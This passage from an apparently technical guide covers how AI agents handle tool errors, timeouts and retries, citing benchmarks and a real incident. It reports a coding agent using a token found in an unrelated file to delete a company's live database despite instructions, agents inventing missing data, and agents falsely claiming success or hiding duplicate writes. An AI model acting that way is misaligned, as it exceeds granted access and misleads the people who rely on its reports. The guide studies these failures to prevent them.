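| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.7 | 33.5 | 73.3 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8 | 49.2 | 48.6 | 79.8 |
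| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9 | 51.4 | 81.2 | 96.1 |

Training on recoveries helped three of the models far more than training on successful runs did. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, whose gain over training on successful runs came entirely from the examples. The full system also made false claims of success much rarer. With Llama 3.1 8B, the agent wrongly claimed success after 19% of failures, down from 82%.

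These are early results on small models. GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the answers, so a high score partly reflects what GPT-5 rates as a good recovery. Vuddanti and colleagues used four methods for comparison, but none was the same model with only a warning added to its prompt, which would have been a useful test.

In work from 2026, the warning in ToolMaze and the receipts of Panthi and Abdelfattah both produced large gains without any training. But Zhu and colleagues found that recovery improved much more slowly with model size than ordinary task success did, and they suggest that models may need training aimed at recovery. They cite Fission-GRPO, a 2026 method that trains models to recover from execution errors, but ToolMaze doesn't test it.

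### When an agent improvises a way around an error

An agent that can't get past an error sometimes makes up the data it is missing. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent six tasks in which a data service refused access to the data it needed. With ordinary error messages, the agent still wrote a results file in a third of the runs with Qwen3 8B and half of those with Qwen3 32B, so it must have made up the contents. When the researchers added a note advising it to tell the user, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file.

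A workaround can also destroy data. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, gives the fullest first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system. It found mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

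The agent didn't have the access it needed for this, so it searched and found a token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data. The agent then sent a single request that deleted the live volume and the backups stored on it. At first, the newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

Writing for Railway, Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to the whole account and that the request took effect immediately. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the interface the agent used did not. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported, and extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions.

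Reports differ on what came before the deletion. eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* also mentions the mismatched credentials but relies on Crane's post. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misunderstanding of a routine task, and Abdelwahab writes only that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated. These accounts are compatible, but the detail about credentials comes only from Crane. He published the deletion request but no log or error text from before it. The agent also mentioned the mismatch when Crane later asked it to explain itself, but such an explanation is weak evidence of what caused the decision.

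An unexpected obstacle therefore probably set off the deletion, but nobody has shown that it reached the agent as an error message from a tool. Either way, the agent should have stopped when it found that the credentials didn't match. Instead, it searched for access it hadn't been given for the task, then guessed that the deletion would affect only the test system.

Crane also reports that the agent's instructions forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them. The instructions didn't prevent the deletion, so a harness shouldn't rely on the prompt alone to block such actions. If the token had covered only web domains, Railway would have refused the request.

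### When to stop

An agent should stop when no action it is allowed to take can complete the step. It should usually stop after the first 403 error, because the service has decided that the agent may not do what it requested. It should also stop when a tool is no longer available and has no approved substitute, or when the retry budget has run out. If the only way forward is to delete something, use credentials meant for another purpose, or spend more than the user agreed to, the agent should stop and ask, because the user might object even if the service accepts the request.

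Stopping too readily is also a problem, because it leaves people to handle errors that a retry could have fixed. Suppose ten orders in a thousand fail with a transient shipping error. If the agent stops each time, a clerk must handle all ten, but if it makes up to three retries, each with a 50% chance of success, only one or two are left.

The agent's final message should include what has and hasn't been done, as well as the error. If the carrier refuses the booking after the agent has charged the card, the clerk needs to know that the customer has paid €80, that the order record shows "paid", and that no shipment or email has gone out. The clerk can then correct the account's permissions and continue from the booking without charging the card again.

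## Setting time limits and handling slow responses

A delay can cause harm even if every call eventually succeeds, because things can change while the agent waits. For example, a customer might cancel an order, or another shopper might buy the last item in stock.

As *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out, a language model processes tokens (small pieces of text) and doesn't perceive elapsed time. A booking confirmation that took ten minutes looks the same in the model's context as one that took a second, unless the harness adds the elapsed time. The harness therefore has to keep track of time and enforce the limits.

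### Choosing a timeout

A timeout is the longest the harness will wait for a reply. The developer can choose it from the tool's past response times, where the slowest few per cent matter more than the average. Suppose half of the shop's card charges finish within 1 second, 95% within 3 seconds, 99% within 8 and 99.9% within 30. The 99th percentile is then 8 seconds. A timeout at that point cuts off 1% of the charges that would have succeeded, which leaves about five unknown outcomes a day if the shop makes 500 charges:

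| Timeout | Successful charges cut off | Unknown outcomes from these per day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 5% | 25 |
| 8 seconds | 1% | 5 |
| 30 seconds | 0.1% | 0.5 |

A longer limit also makes a timeout a more reliable sign of failure. Suppose one further charge a day is lost and never goes through. With the 8-second limit, about five in six timeouts are late commits (charges that still go through), so an agent that assumed failure would usually be wrong. The 30-second limit lowers that share to about one in three.

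Raising the limit from 8 to 30 seconds adds at most 22 seconds of waiting to each of about six charges a day, or just over two minutes in total. That delay is worth accepting to have four or five fewer payments to investigate. During an outage, however, every charge would stall for 30 seconds until a circuit breaker stopped the calls. Reads can have a much shorter limit, because the agent can safely repeat them.

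Logged response times can be misleading. If the harness already stops waiting after 10 seconds, its log contains no response times above 10 seconds, so the developer needs a trial period with a generous limit. A 99.9th percentile based on 1,000 calls also depends on the one or two slowest calls. The harness should wait longer than the tool's own code does. If a payment tool makes up to three attempts of 20 seconds each and the harness gives up after 30 seconds, the tool may still charge the card afterwards.

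The Model Context Protocol advises developers to set a timeout for every request. When a client using HTTP closes the response stream, the server must treat this as a cancellation. But a cancellation can't reverse a completed payment, so it's still unknown whether the charge went through.

### Deadlines for the whole task

Separate timeouts don't limit the length of a run, since twenty calls that each take 25 seconds add up to more than eight minutes. The task therefore needs its own deadline, and each call should get only what is left of it:

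time limit for a call = min(the tool's own timeout, time left − reserve)

The reserve is the time needed to finish properly after the call. Suppose the shop allows 60 seconds to close an order, and 35 are left after the charge. If the harness reserves 10 seconds for the email and the final message, the booking can take at most 25, even if its usual timeout is 30. Retries and the model's reasoning also count toward the 60 seconds.

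If the service accepts a deadline, the harness should send one with the request. Without one, a booking could sit in the carrier's queue for two minutes and go through after the agent has told a clerk that it failed. Before the first write, the harness should also check how much time is left. If there isn't enough for both the charge and the booking, it is better not to start, because a deadline that expires between them leaves a paid order without a shipment.

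An agent can plan better if it can look up the time left. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), the instructions tell a coding agent that commands stop after 120 seconds unless it sets a longer limit. A separate tool reports on the time budget for the whole task, and the harness ends the run when the budget runs out. *Late but Valuable* (2026) mentions a 2026 system by Öztürk and Artuner that predicts whether the agent can meet its deadline and restricts its tools accordingly.

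### Ways to wait

An agent can wait for a slow tool in three ways:

| Method | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block until the reply arrives | Calls that take seconds | The agent can do nothing else, and a broken connection can lose the reply |
| Submit a job and ask for its status at intervals (polling) | Jobs that take minutes or hours | The agent learns the result up to one interval late |
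| Continue with other work until notified | Several independent tasks | A notification can get lost, and the agent may act as if it already had the result |

The harness should do the polling, for the same reasons it should handle retries. If it checks every 5 seconds, a five-minute job takes about 60 requests, and the result arrives 2.5 seconds late on average.

*Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) explains that MCP tool calls block by default. The extension, defined in Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, lets a server return a task ID instead of a result. The client declares with each request that it supports tasks, and the server decides whether to create one. If it does, the client polls at the interval the server suggests and can also subscribe to status notifications if the server offers them.

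For writes, the client should save the task ID to permanent storage so that it can resume polling after a crash. The status "completed" also covers results with `isError` set to true, so it doesn't mean that the tool succeeded. Cancelling is only a request, so a booking may still go through after the server acknowledges the cancellation.

The first reply can also get lost. The client then has no task ID, and according to Vaswani, the current version no longer has a method for listing tasks. A charge that runs as a task therefore still needs an idempotency key.

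Tasks began in November 2025 as an experimental part of the MCP core and became an extension in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the proposal for this change, Model Context Protocol's *2663 tasks extension*, Tasks is meant to return to the core once it is stable and widely used. Until then, developers have to check that both the client and the server support it.

### Working on something else meanwhile

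Continuing with other work saves time only if the agent remembers which results it is still waiting for. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 19 models two or three unrelated tasks at once and delaying every tool result. After each call, the agent could wait or switch to another task, but it had to complete the steps within each task in a fixed order.

The best model, GPT-4.1, completed all its tasks correctly in 38.1% of 712 cases, compared with 32.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31.3% for GPT-5. Scoring required the agent to match the reference sequence of calls as well as reach the right end state. On the end state alone, GPT-4.1 scored 64.9%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the best current ones may do much better.

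The weaker models often started the next step before the previous result arrived, and sometimes made up the missing values. In the shop, such an agent could email a customer an invented tracking number while the booking was still pending. The harness can prevent this by blocking the email until the booking tool returns a confirmation.

Even when tool calls run in the background, a typical agent still receives each result as a later entry in its context, according to *Continuous Interaction Diffusion* (2026). *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) tries a different design, in which several copies of a model run at once and see each other's progress, but describes this ability as not yet reliable.

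### Sending a duplicate request

The harness can also handle a slow reply by hedging, which means sending the same request again while the first is still running and using whichever answer arrives first. Suppose the shop's order lookups take as long as its charges, and the harness sends a second lookup whenever the first has taken 3 seconds. Only 5% of lookups need a duplicate. The agent waits more than 8 seconds only if the first lookup takes over 8 seconds (a 1% chance) and the second takes over 5. If 2% of lookups take over 5 seconds, and the two delays are independent, this happens once in 5,000 lookups instead of once in 100.

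Like failures, though, delays are often correlated. An overloaded database slows both copies of a request, and the duplicates add to the load. The harness should therefore limit duplicates in the same way as retries.

Hedging is safe for reads because the agent can ignore the slower answer. With an ordinary write, both copies can take effect. An idempotency key prevents this only if the service correctly handles two simultaneous requests with the same key. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction for tool calls that an agent starts early to save time, holding back sensitive calls until they are confirmed.

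### How well agents keep to time

Most agent tests pause the simulated environment while the model generates text, but *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) keeps the clock running. It uses Agents Research Environments (ARE), a platform introduced in *ARE* (2025), to simulate a smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools. Messages and other events arrive on their own schedule, and the harness adds any new notifications to the context before each model call.

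In one task, the agent messages some colleagues to ask who will order a cab, and has to order it itself if nobody replies within three minutes. The test compares each write with a reference solution and checks that it happened within an allowed time window. GPT-5 became better at long sequences of actions when it reasoned more, but worse at tasks with time limits:

| GPT-5 reasoning setting | Long sequences of actions | Tasks with time limits |
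|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking had the best score on the timed tasks, at 8.5%. When the researchers stopped counting the time models took to generate text, GPT-5 on its high setting rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet without extended thinking rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Slow generation caused many failures, but both models still failed most tasks when generation time didn't count. A developer whose agent must meet tight deadlines should test a faster model or a lower reasoning setting, even if it scores worse on ordinary tasks.

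Newer models seem to do better, although the tests aren't directly comparable. *Words to World* (2026) used a simulated home that keeps changing while the agent observes and reasons. Of 15 tasks with timing requirements, Claude Code with Opus 5 met all the requirements on 10, and Codex met them on 8 with each of two OpenAI models, Astra and Sol. The two-task gap is too small to rank them, but even these agents failed at least a third of the tasks. Some other agents never set up the future actions they needed.

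### Whether agents notice that information is old

An agent also needs a sense of time to decide whether an earlier tool result is still valid. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,864 conversations in 76 settings, from stock prices to published regulations. Each conversation ended with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier result or by calling the tool again. The researchers made three versions of each conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before the question, and asked people which response they preferred. They kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference.

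The score averages a model's rate of agreement with people in cases where they wanted a new tool call and its rate in cases where they didn't, so random guessing gives 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none exceeded 65%. Timestamps led most models to call tools more often, both when people wanted a new call and when they thought the old result was good enough. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, which suggests they judged a result's age partly by the number of messages.

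A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples clearly helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but few of the other models. Training on the human preferences produced large gains, but the researchers tried it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

All 18 models are from 2025 or earlier. Still, enforcing a maximum data age in the harness is safer than relying on timestamps alone, especially since scores hardly improved when Cheng and colleagues gave the models the exact time elapsed. For example, the harness could require the agent to reread the delivery address before booking a shipment if the last read is over a minute old.

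### Agents that operate a screen

Some agents have no direct tool for a service, so they use its website or program as a person would. The agent takes a screenshot, decides what to do, and clicks at a position on the screen. If the page changes between the screenshot and the click, the click can land on something else.

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured this gap on ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. It averaged 6.5 seconds and ranged from 3.2 to 13.2, which is long enough for ordinary pages to change. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source browser agents and found this problem to be widespread. They show an advert on the Forbes homepage that loads late and covers the spot where an agent was about to click. A price can also change while the "buy" button stays in place, or a one-time code can expire.

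To measure how often clicks go astray, Xu changed the screen on purpose one second after the screenshot. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, with 45 trials for each change:

| Change after the screenshot | Clicks that hit the wrong thing | With a check just before the click |
|---|---|---|
| A small banner appears in the corner | 0% | 0% |
| A warning window fills the screen | 66.7% | 0% |
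| A window covers the "Place Order" button | 100% | 0% |
| An invisible layer covers the web page | 100% | 97.8% |

These rates come from simulated attacks, so accidental changes should cause far fewer wrong clicks. The exact position also matters. The window over the button received 57.8% of GPT-4o's clicks but none of Qwen3.6-plus's, because Qwen3.6-plus aimed slightly lower.

The check takes a second screenshot just before the click and compares it with the first, around the target and across the rest of the screen. It also looks for new windows with suspicious titles. If anything important has changed, the harness cancels the click. The check took less than 0.1 seconds and caused no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials, although a page with moving adverts might trigger some.

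Comparing screenshots can't detect a change that leaves the picture the same, such as the invisible layer. Jiang and colleagues monitor the web page's structure and layout while the agent plans, and cancel the action if a relevant part has changed. This shortens the gap in which a change can go unnoticed from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, but doesn't remove it. After cancelling a click, the harness should give the model a new screenshot, because the right action may have changed.

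Agents can also act before a page has finished loading, which *OS-Omni* (2026) lists among the common errors of agents that rely on screenshots. Developers often add a fixed pause after each click. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found pauses ranging from 0 to 10 seconds in the official scripts for one benchmark, OSWorld. If the pause is too short, the agent may act on a half-loaded page, but a long pause wastes time and can make the agent miss a message that appears only briefly.

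*Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) lets an agent wait until the screen has changed and then stopped changing. The wait can end too soon, because a page may pause while it loads. Su and colleagues therefore trained a small model to watch the screen continuously and judge whether it is ready. The model can also interrupt the agent's reasoning when a new window appears, or cancel a click whose target has disappeared.

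On 100 OSWorld tasks, this cut the time spent on anything other than reasoning by 33%, with about the same success rate (68.0% against 66.3%). On 49 web tasks with changing pages, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2% for the larger of two agents and stayed level for the smaller one. The time saved is the clearer benefit, since the larger agent's gain amounts to only about two more tasks.

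## Deciding whether to repeat a write whose outcome is unknown

Suppose the agent requests the €80 charge and the harness reports a timeout. Whether the agent should send the charge again depends on something it can't see:

| What happened to the request | What the agent sees | Result of sending it again without a key |
|---|---|---|
| It never ran | Timeout | The customer pays once |
| It ran, but the network lost the reply | Timeout | The customer pays twice |
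| It is still in progress and will go through later | Timeout | The customer pays twice |
| It ran in part | Timeout | Part of the work happens twice |

A single charge is rarely left partly complete, but a tool that bills three customers in one call might stop after the first. A 500 error (a general server error) also leaves it unclear what the operation changed, if anything. The payment company Stripe therefore tells developers, in *Advanced error handling*, to treat the outcome of a 500 as indeterminate.

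Reading the error more carefully doesn't help an agent tell whether a timed-out write went through. Li ran pairs of tests that differed only in whether the write had gone through. The agent took the same first action in 87% of the pairs, about as often as in two runs of an identical test (82%).

If only the first two rows were possible, the agent could check whether the write had gone through before repeating it. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of a user's eight coworkers, and the payment app returned a 500 error. In one run, the agent started sending the payments again before checking whether the earlier ones had gone through. Checking first gives the right result whether or not a payment has gone through, but it can fail when the original request is still in progress.

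### A procedure for the decision

The agent or its harness can work through four steps:

1. If the first request carried an idempotency key that the service accepts and still remembers, send the same request again with the same key.
2. Otherwise, look up whether the write took effect, allowing for the visibility lag. If it did, continue without repeating it.
3. If the write isn't there, repeat it only once the original request can no longer go through. This requires a documented limit on how long the service may take.
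4. If no such limit exists, ask a person who can find out, or report the outcome as uncertain.

Idempotent writes, such as setting the order to "paid", don't need this procedure unless someone has changed the status in the meantime.

*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a test of retry decisions, uses much the same standard. It counts a retry as justified if a valid key protects it or if the evidence shows that the original request has ended without any effect. A retry that meets neither condition can turn out well only by luck.

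For the third step, the earliest useful time to check is:

time of check = time sent + processing limit + visibility lag

Suppose the agent sends a shipment booking at 12:00, and the carrier promises to complete or drop every request within two minutes. The list of bookings can lag by up to five minutes, so a booking that is still missing at 12:07 will never appear, and the agent can safely book again. The shop allows only 60 seconds to close an order, so the harness should set this order aside and schedule the check for 12:07.

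The procedure can be too strict for writes that do little harm when repeated. If a request to send a confirmation email times out and the log of sent mail is still empty two minutes later, the shop might prefer to risk sending a second email than to risk sending none, but it shouldn't make the same choice for a card charge.

### Reading back the right record

A read-back that finds the charge shows that the write succeeded, provided it is the right charge. The customer may have bought something else for €80 on the same day, so the agent should search by order number. Stripe recommends storing such an identifier with each payment. The agent should also check every field that matters, because a half-finished write can leave a record that lacks its amount.

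An empty result is much weaker evidence that the write failed. According to Stripe's *Search charges*, new charges normally become searchable in under a minute, but the search can be up to an hour behind during an outage. Timeouts are also most likely during an outage, so the agent is most likely to need the read-back when it is least reliable. Stripe advises against using search to confirm a charge that someone has just made.

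*Read consistency*, by the billing company Chargebee, recommends fetching the individual record because Chargebee's lists can be out of date. But fetching a record usually requires its ID, which may have been in the lost reply. The shop should therefore choose its own identifier before sending the request, if the service allows it.

When Li's agents checked before resending a write whose reply had been lost, they created duplicates in 13.4% of cases if the lookup lagged and 0.8% if it was up to date. In a separate test, deleting the statements about lag from the tool descriptions raised the duplicate rate from 22% to 34%. The inventory's entries on visibility lag should therefore also appear in the tool descriptions.

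### Why checking alone can't prevent duplicates

Li proves that no amount of checking is enough if a request can go through after an unlimited delay. Suppose a shipment booking without a key times out, and the agent acts only on what it observes. Suppose also that if the booking never ran, the agent always gets the parcel booked within ten minutes. The proof then has four steps:

1. If the original request never ran, the parcel gets booked only if the agent sends a second request. The agent therefore does so within ten minutes.
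2. Now suppose that the original request is instead waiting in the carrier's queue and will go through after twenty minutes. For the first ten minutes, every lookup comes back empty, just as if the request had never ran.
3. The agent has seen exactly the same things in both cases, so it sends a second request here too.
4. After twenty minutes, the original request also goes through, and the carrier sends two parcels.

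The same argument works for any time limit. If the agent always finishes within time T when the original write never ran, a delay longer than T plus the visibility lag leads to a duplicate write.

The proof assumes that lookups show only completed writes. If the carrier also listed requests in progress, the agent could see that it should wait. A documented time limit on processing also removes the problem, because the agent can wait until the limit has passed. Without either, an agent that never risks a duplicate must sometimes leave the booking unmade and hand it to someone else.

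### Why reusing the key is enough

Li's other proof shows that a key solves the problem if the service carries out the request for each key at most once, returns the original outcome when the agent repeats a request, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent then resends the request with the same key until it receives a confirmation.

In every row of the table above, the write happens exactly once. It can't happen twice because the original request and every repeat carry the same key, and the agent keeps trying until the service confirms it. For instance, if the original charge is still in progress when the repeat arrives, only one of the two can take money.

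The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026) simulates a service that checks for an existing key when a request arrives but records the key only when the write is complete. When a repeat with the same key arrives before the original has finished, the service finds no record of the key and runs the repeat as well, so the customer pays twice.

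A service can avoid this by reserving the key as soon as the first request arrives. If an earlier request with the same key is still running, Stripe may return a 409 ("conflict"). The agent should then wait and resend with the same key, since a new key could start another charge.

Repeating a request with the same idempotency key may never confirm the write, even when the key system works correctly. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 of its API saves the first response once execution has begun and returns it for every repeat, even if it is a 500 error. The customer won't be charged twice, but the agent has to look up the payment to learn whether the first attempt succeeded. Version 2 instead tries to complete the failed work when it receives the request again.

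### How often agents create duplicates

Li built the LIMBO benchmark to measure how agents handle these situations. It simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. The tasks come from twelve templates, such as billing several customers and then notifying the finance team. A program, rather than a language model, judges the result by comparing the recorded effects with those the task required.

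The twelve fault modes include clear errors, such as a rate limit, as well as lost replies, misleading 500s, half-finished batches and late commits. In another mode, called redelivery, the network delivers one request twice and the agent sees an ordinary success. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models, and each instruction normally ended by asking for every action to happen exactly once. These are the duplicate rates for seven of the models:

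| Model | Lost reply, misleading 500 or partial batch | Late commit | Redelivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |

The six models that Li classes as frontier models duplicated a write in 0.5% of episodes when only the reply was lost, because they checked before retrying. The rate was 8% with a misleading 500 error, 56% with a late commit and 74% with redelivery. Redelivery gives the agent no sign of trouble, so the duplication rate barely differs between models, and only an idempotency key on the first request can prevent the duplicate.

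When a write took effect after the error, agents usually checked for it too early. Of those that resent the write within a minute, 69% created a duplicate. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending also created one, mostly because they counted the visibility lag from the error instead of from when the write took effect. If an email goes out 90 seconds after the error and takes another 120 seconds to appear in the sent folder, a check two minutes after the error won't find it.

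Duplicates were less common when agents had no way to check whether a write had succeeded. The duplicate rate was 13% for writes without a lookup, 28% with an up-to-date lookup and 31% with one that lagged. Without a lookup, the frontier models asked the simulated operator for help in 87% of cases, but when they had one, they trusted an empty result. A lookup is still worth having, but its description should state that a request may still be in progress when the result is empty.

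Li then provided an idempotency key for every write that was unsafe to repeat. The four models in this test used keys in 98% of the episodes with a fault. Duplicates fell from 28% to 4% overall, from 61% to 9% with late commits, and from 74% to 7% with redelivery.

The agents' reports rarely revealed a duplicate. In episodes with a duplicate, agents declared the task complete 90% of the time and listed no uncertain operations 80% of the time, although the final report had a field for them. Agents were no more careful with emails and other irreversible writes than with reversible ones. After an ambiguous fault, they repeated irreversible writes without checking in 9.6% of episodes and reversible writes in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

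These rates measure what happens after a fault, not how often such faults occur in real services. The late commits in LIMBO were quite late, at 90 seconds in the main experiment. In the shop's example figures, 99.9% of successful charges finish within 30 seconds, so a check two minutes later would find nearly all of them. The simulated operator always knew the true outcome, but a real clerk may have to ask the carrier.

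### Asking for exactly one effect

Li's agents duplicated writes more often when they were not told to act exactly once. Duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a lookup could resolve, and from 58% to 71% for late commits. Weaker models accounted for most of the increase in the faults that a lookup could resolve.

But an agent can also take a request for exactly one invoice, ticket or charge too literally. Retinraj gave GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna tasks with this wording in which the first write timed out without running, so the agent needed to send it again. Sol completed none of 144 tasks and Luna completed 10. When Retinraj added a sentence explaining that "exactly one" referred to the final effect and not the number of attempts, Sol completed all 144 and Luna completed 132.

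Describing the recovery steps worked even better, and both models completed every task. The steps were to check the original request, check again if it was still in progress, and resend it with the same key if it was absent. The shop's prompt should therefore ask for one charge per order and explain how to recover from a timeout.

### How long to wait

If a service doesn't support idempotency keys, the harness can wait before it lets the agent repeat a write. Li tested this with four models. The harness held back an identical request until the chosen waiting time and the visibility lag had passed, then checked whether the original had gone through.

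In one version, every late request went through after 90 seconds. In the other, the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, with many short delays and a long tail of slow ones. The table shows how often the task ended with exactly the required effects, along with the average simulated time per episode:

| Method | Fixed 90-second delay | Delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Check without waiting | 38%, 2.8 minutes | 36%, 2.8 minutes |
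| Wait 60 seconds | 43%, 3.2 minutes | 42%, 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 120 seconds | 99%, 3.8 minutes | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99%, 6.2 minutes | 67%, 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84%, 49.9 minutes |
| Use keys, with help from the harness | 93%, 1.5 minutes | 94%, 1.5 minutes |

When the delay is fixed, waiting works if the wait is longer than the delay. Waiting two minutes did slightly better than keys, because agents didn't always use the keys properly.

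With variable delays, each extra minute helps less. Li drew the delays so that equal ratios were equally likely, which means that a delay between one and two minutes was as likely as one between thirty minutes and an hour. The expected share of delays shorter than a wait of w seconds is:

share = ln(w / 40) / ln(7200 / 40)

By this calculation, a five-minute wait covers 39% of delays and an hour covers 87%, with each doubling of the wait adding only about 13 percentage points. Of the delays Li drew, an hour covered 82%. Agents succeeded slightly more often, 84% of the time, because some never sent the write again and so couldn't duplicate it.

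The exact figures depend on Li's choice of delays. A wait of more than two hours would have covered all of them, but only because the simulated delays had a maximum. A developer can't find such a maximum from past response times, since a future request may be slower than any so far. The carrier has to guarantee one, for example by dropping any booking it hasn't processed within two minutes.

### How keys fail

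In Li's tests of late commits with keys available, agents reused the original key in 432 repeated requests and created no duplicates. In another 56 cases, the first request had no key, and 68% of these produced a duplicate. Adding a key to the second request doesn't help, because the service can't connect it to the first. In two cases, the agent changed the key for the retry, for instance by adding "retry1" to the end, and both produced duplicates.

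An agent can also pick up the wrong key from its context. Liu and colleagues gave models a timed-out request, its original key and clear rules about how keys work, then asked for a single decision. Some prompts also included a second, invalid key, and its description varied. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key a "candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "alternative key string".

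The pattern held across three more phrasings of each kind, with 27 of 120 decisions correct for one kind and 113 of 120 for the other. Only Luna showed it, as GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time in the original test. All three models ran without extended reasoning, so Luna might do better with it. The simplest precaution is to keep keys out of the model's context.

Liu and colleagues replayed each decision in three situations: the original request had failed permanently, was still in progress, or had succeeded but wasn't visible yet. Luna's unjustified retries created duplicates in the last two. A test that used only the first situation would have counted those retries as successes.

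Keys also expire. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in version 1 of its API, while Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of 30 minutes. After Stripe removes a key, it treats the next request with that key as new. If a charge times out on Friday and a clerk restarts the agent on Monday, the old key may no longer prevent a second payment. Stripe tells developers to stop retrying after 24 hours and find out what happened some other way.

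The parameters have to stay the same too. Stripe rejects a repeat if its amount differs from the original, which protects the customer from an agent that recalculates the total between attempts. Other services may behave differently. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin) proposes a common format for sending keys over the web, but the October 2026 version is still a draft. The inventory should therefore record how long each service keeps a key and how it handles a repeat with changed parameters.

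A write may no longer be wanted even if its key is still valid. Suppose the charge times out and the customer cancels the order before the retry. If the original charge never ran, retrying it with the same key charges the customer for a cancelled order. The harness should therefore check that the order is still open before every retry. In *Permission to Retry*, Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) tested recovery rules without a language model on two systems for running agents, LangGraph and Temporal. Retrying with a stable key passed 31 of 42 scenarios on each system. A method that recorded each request and reconciled the record with the available evidence passed all 42, correctly leaving six outcomes unknown.

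### Who should attach the key

The harness should create the key, because it can store the key before sending the request and attach it to every attempt. If the program crashes after sending the charge, the stored key is still available after the restart. The harness should also replace any key that the model makes up for a retry.

Each intended effect should have its own key. For the shop, the key could be "order-1042-charge-1", which stays the same however often the agent retries. If the customer later adds an item and owes another €20, the harness creates "order-1042-charge-2".

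Computing the key from the request itself is less reliable. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content and a time block. This works if the harness computes the key once and saves it. If the harness recomputes the key for each attempt, a retry gets a new key when it rewords an email, comes from a different agent or falls in the next time block. Two deliberate, identical charges within one time block would get the same key, so the service would drop one.

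Retries that the harness makes without telling the model are particularly risky when a write has no idempotency key. Li tested a common setup that repeats a request up to three times after a timeout or server error. The share of episodes with exactly the required effects fell from 72% to 50%, because the harness had created duplicate writes before the model saw any error.

The choice of harness otherwise made little difference. Li ran the same models in GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes, Codex CLI and a minimal harness, and the duplicate rates were between 26% and 30%. When every write accepted a key, GPT-5.6 Sol created no duplicates in any of the four.

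### Adding a check before each retry

*Verified Tool Calls* also tested a wrapper, a layer of software around each tool that checks before retrying. After an ambiguous error, it waits briefly and looks up whether the write took effect. The check can return yes, no or unknown, and the wrapper resends the request only after a "no". The researchers compared this with an agent that retried immediately, using one Gemini Flash-Lite model, two simulated tasks and 300 runs:

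| Level of faults | Activating a customer: duplicates without and with the wrapper | Recording an invoice: duplicates without and with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% and 0% | 32% and 0% |
| Medium | 44% and 16% | 52% and 16% |
| High | 72% and 20% | 76% and 20% |

This overstates the benefit for most agents, because the comparison agent was prompted to retry without checking and to leave out keys. In a separate run, a version that checked but never retried had 20% duplicates, compared with 28% for the full wrapper and 42% for immediate retries. The checks therefore seem to account for most of the improvement.

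Stronger models already check whether a write took effect before repeating it. Li tested a similar wrapper that also attached idempotency keys where the service accepted them and blocked repeats it couldn't verify. The wrapper left the success rate of Claude Opus 5.5 unchanged at 77% but raised that of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash from 59% to 76%.

The wrapper made GPT-6 Sol worse at handling late commits. The model received a message that the wrapper would check before any identical retry, and its requests for help then fell from 12% of cases to 3%. Duplicates rose from 50% to 71%, because the wrapper couldn't detect requests in progress either. A wrapper should therefore report the outcome to the model as unknown, without suggesting that a check will reveal it.

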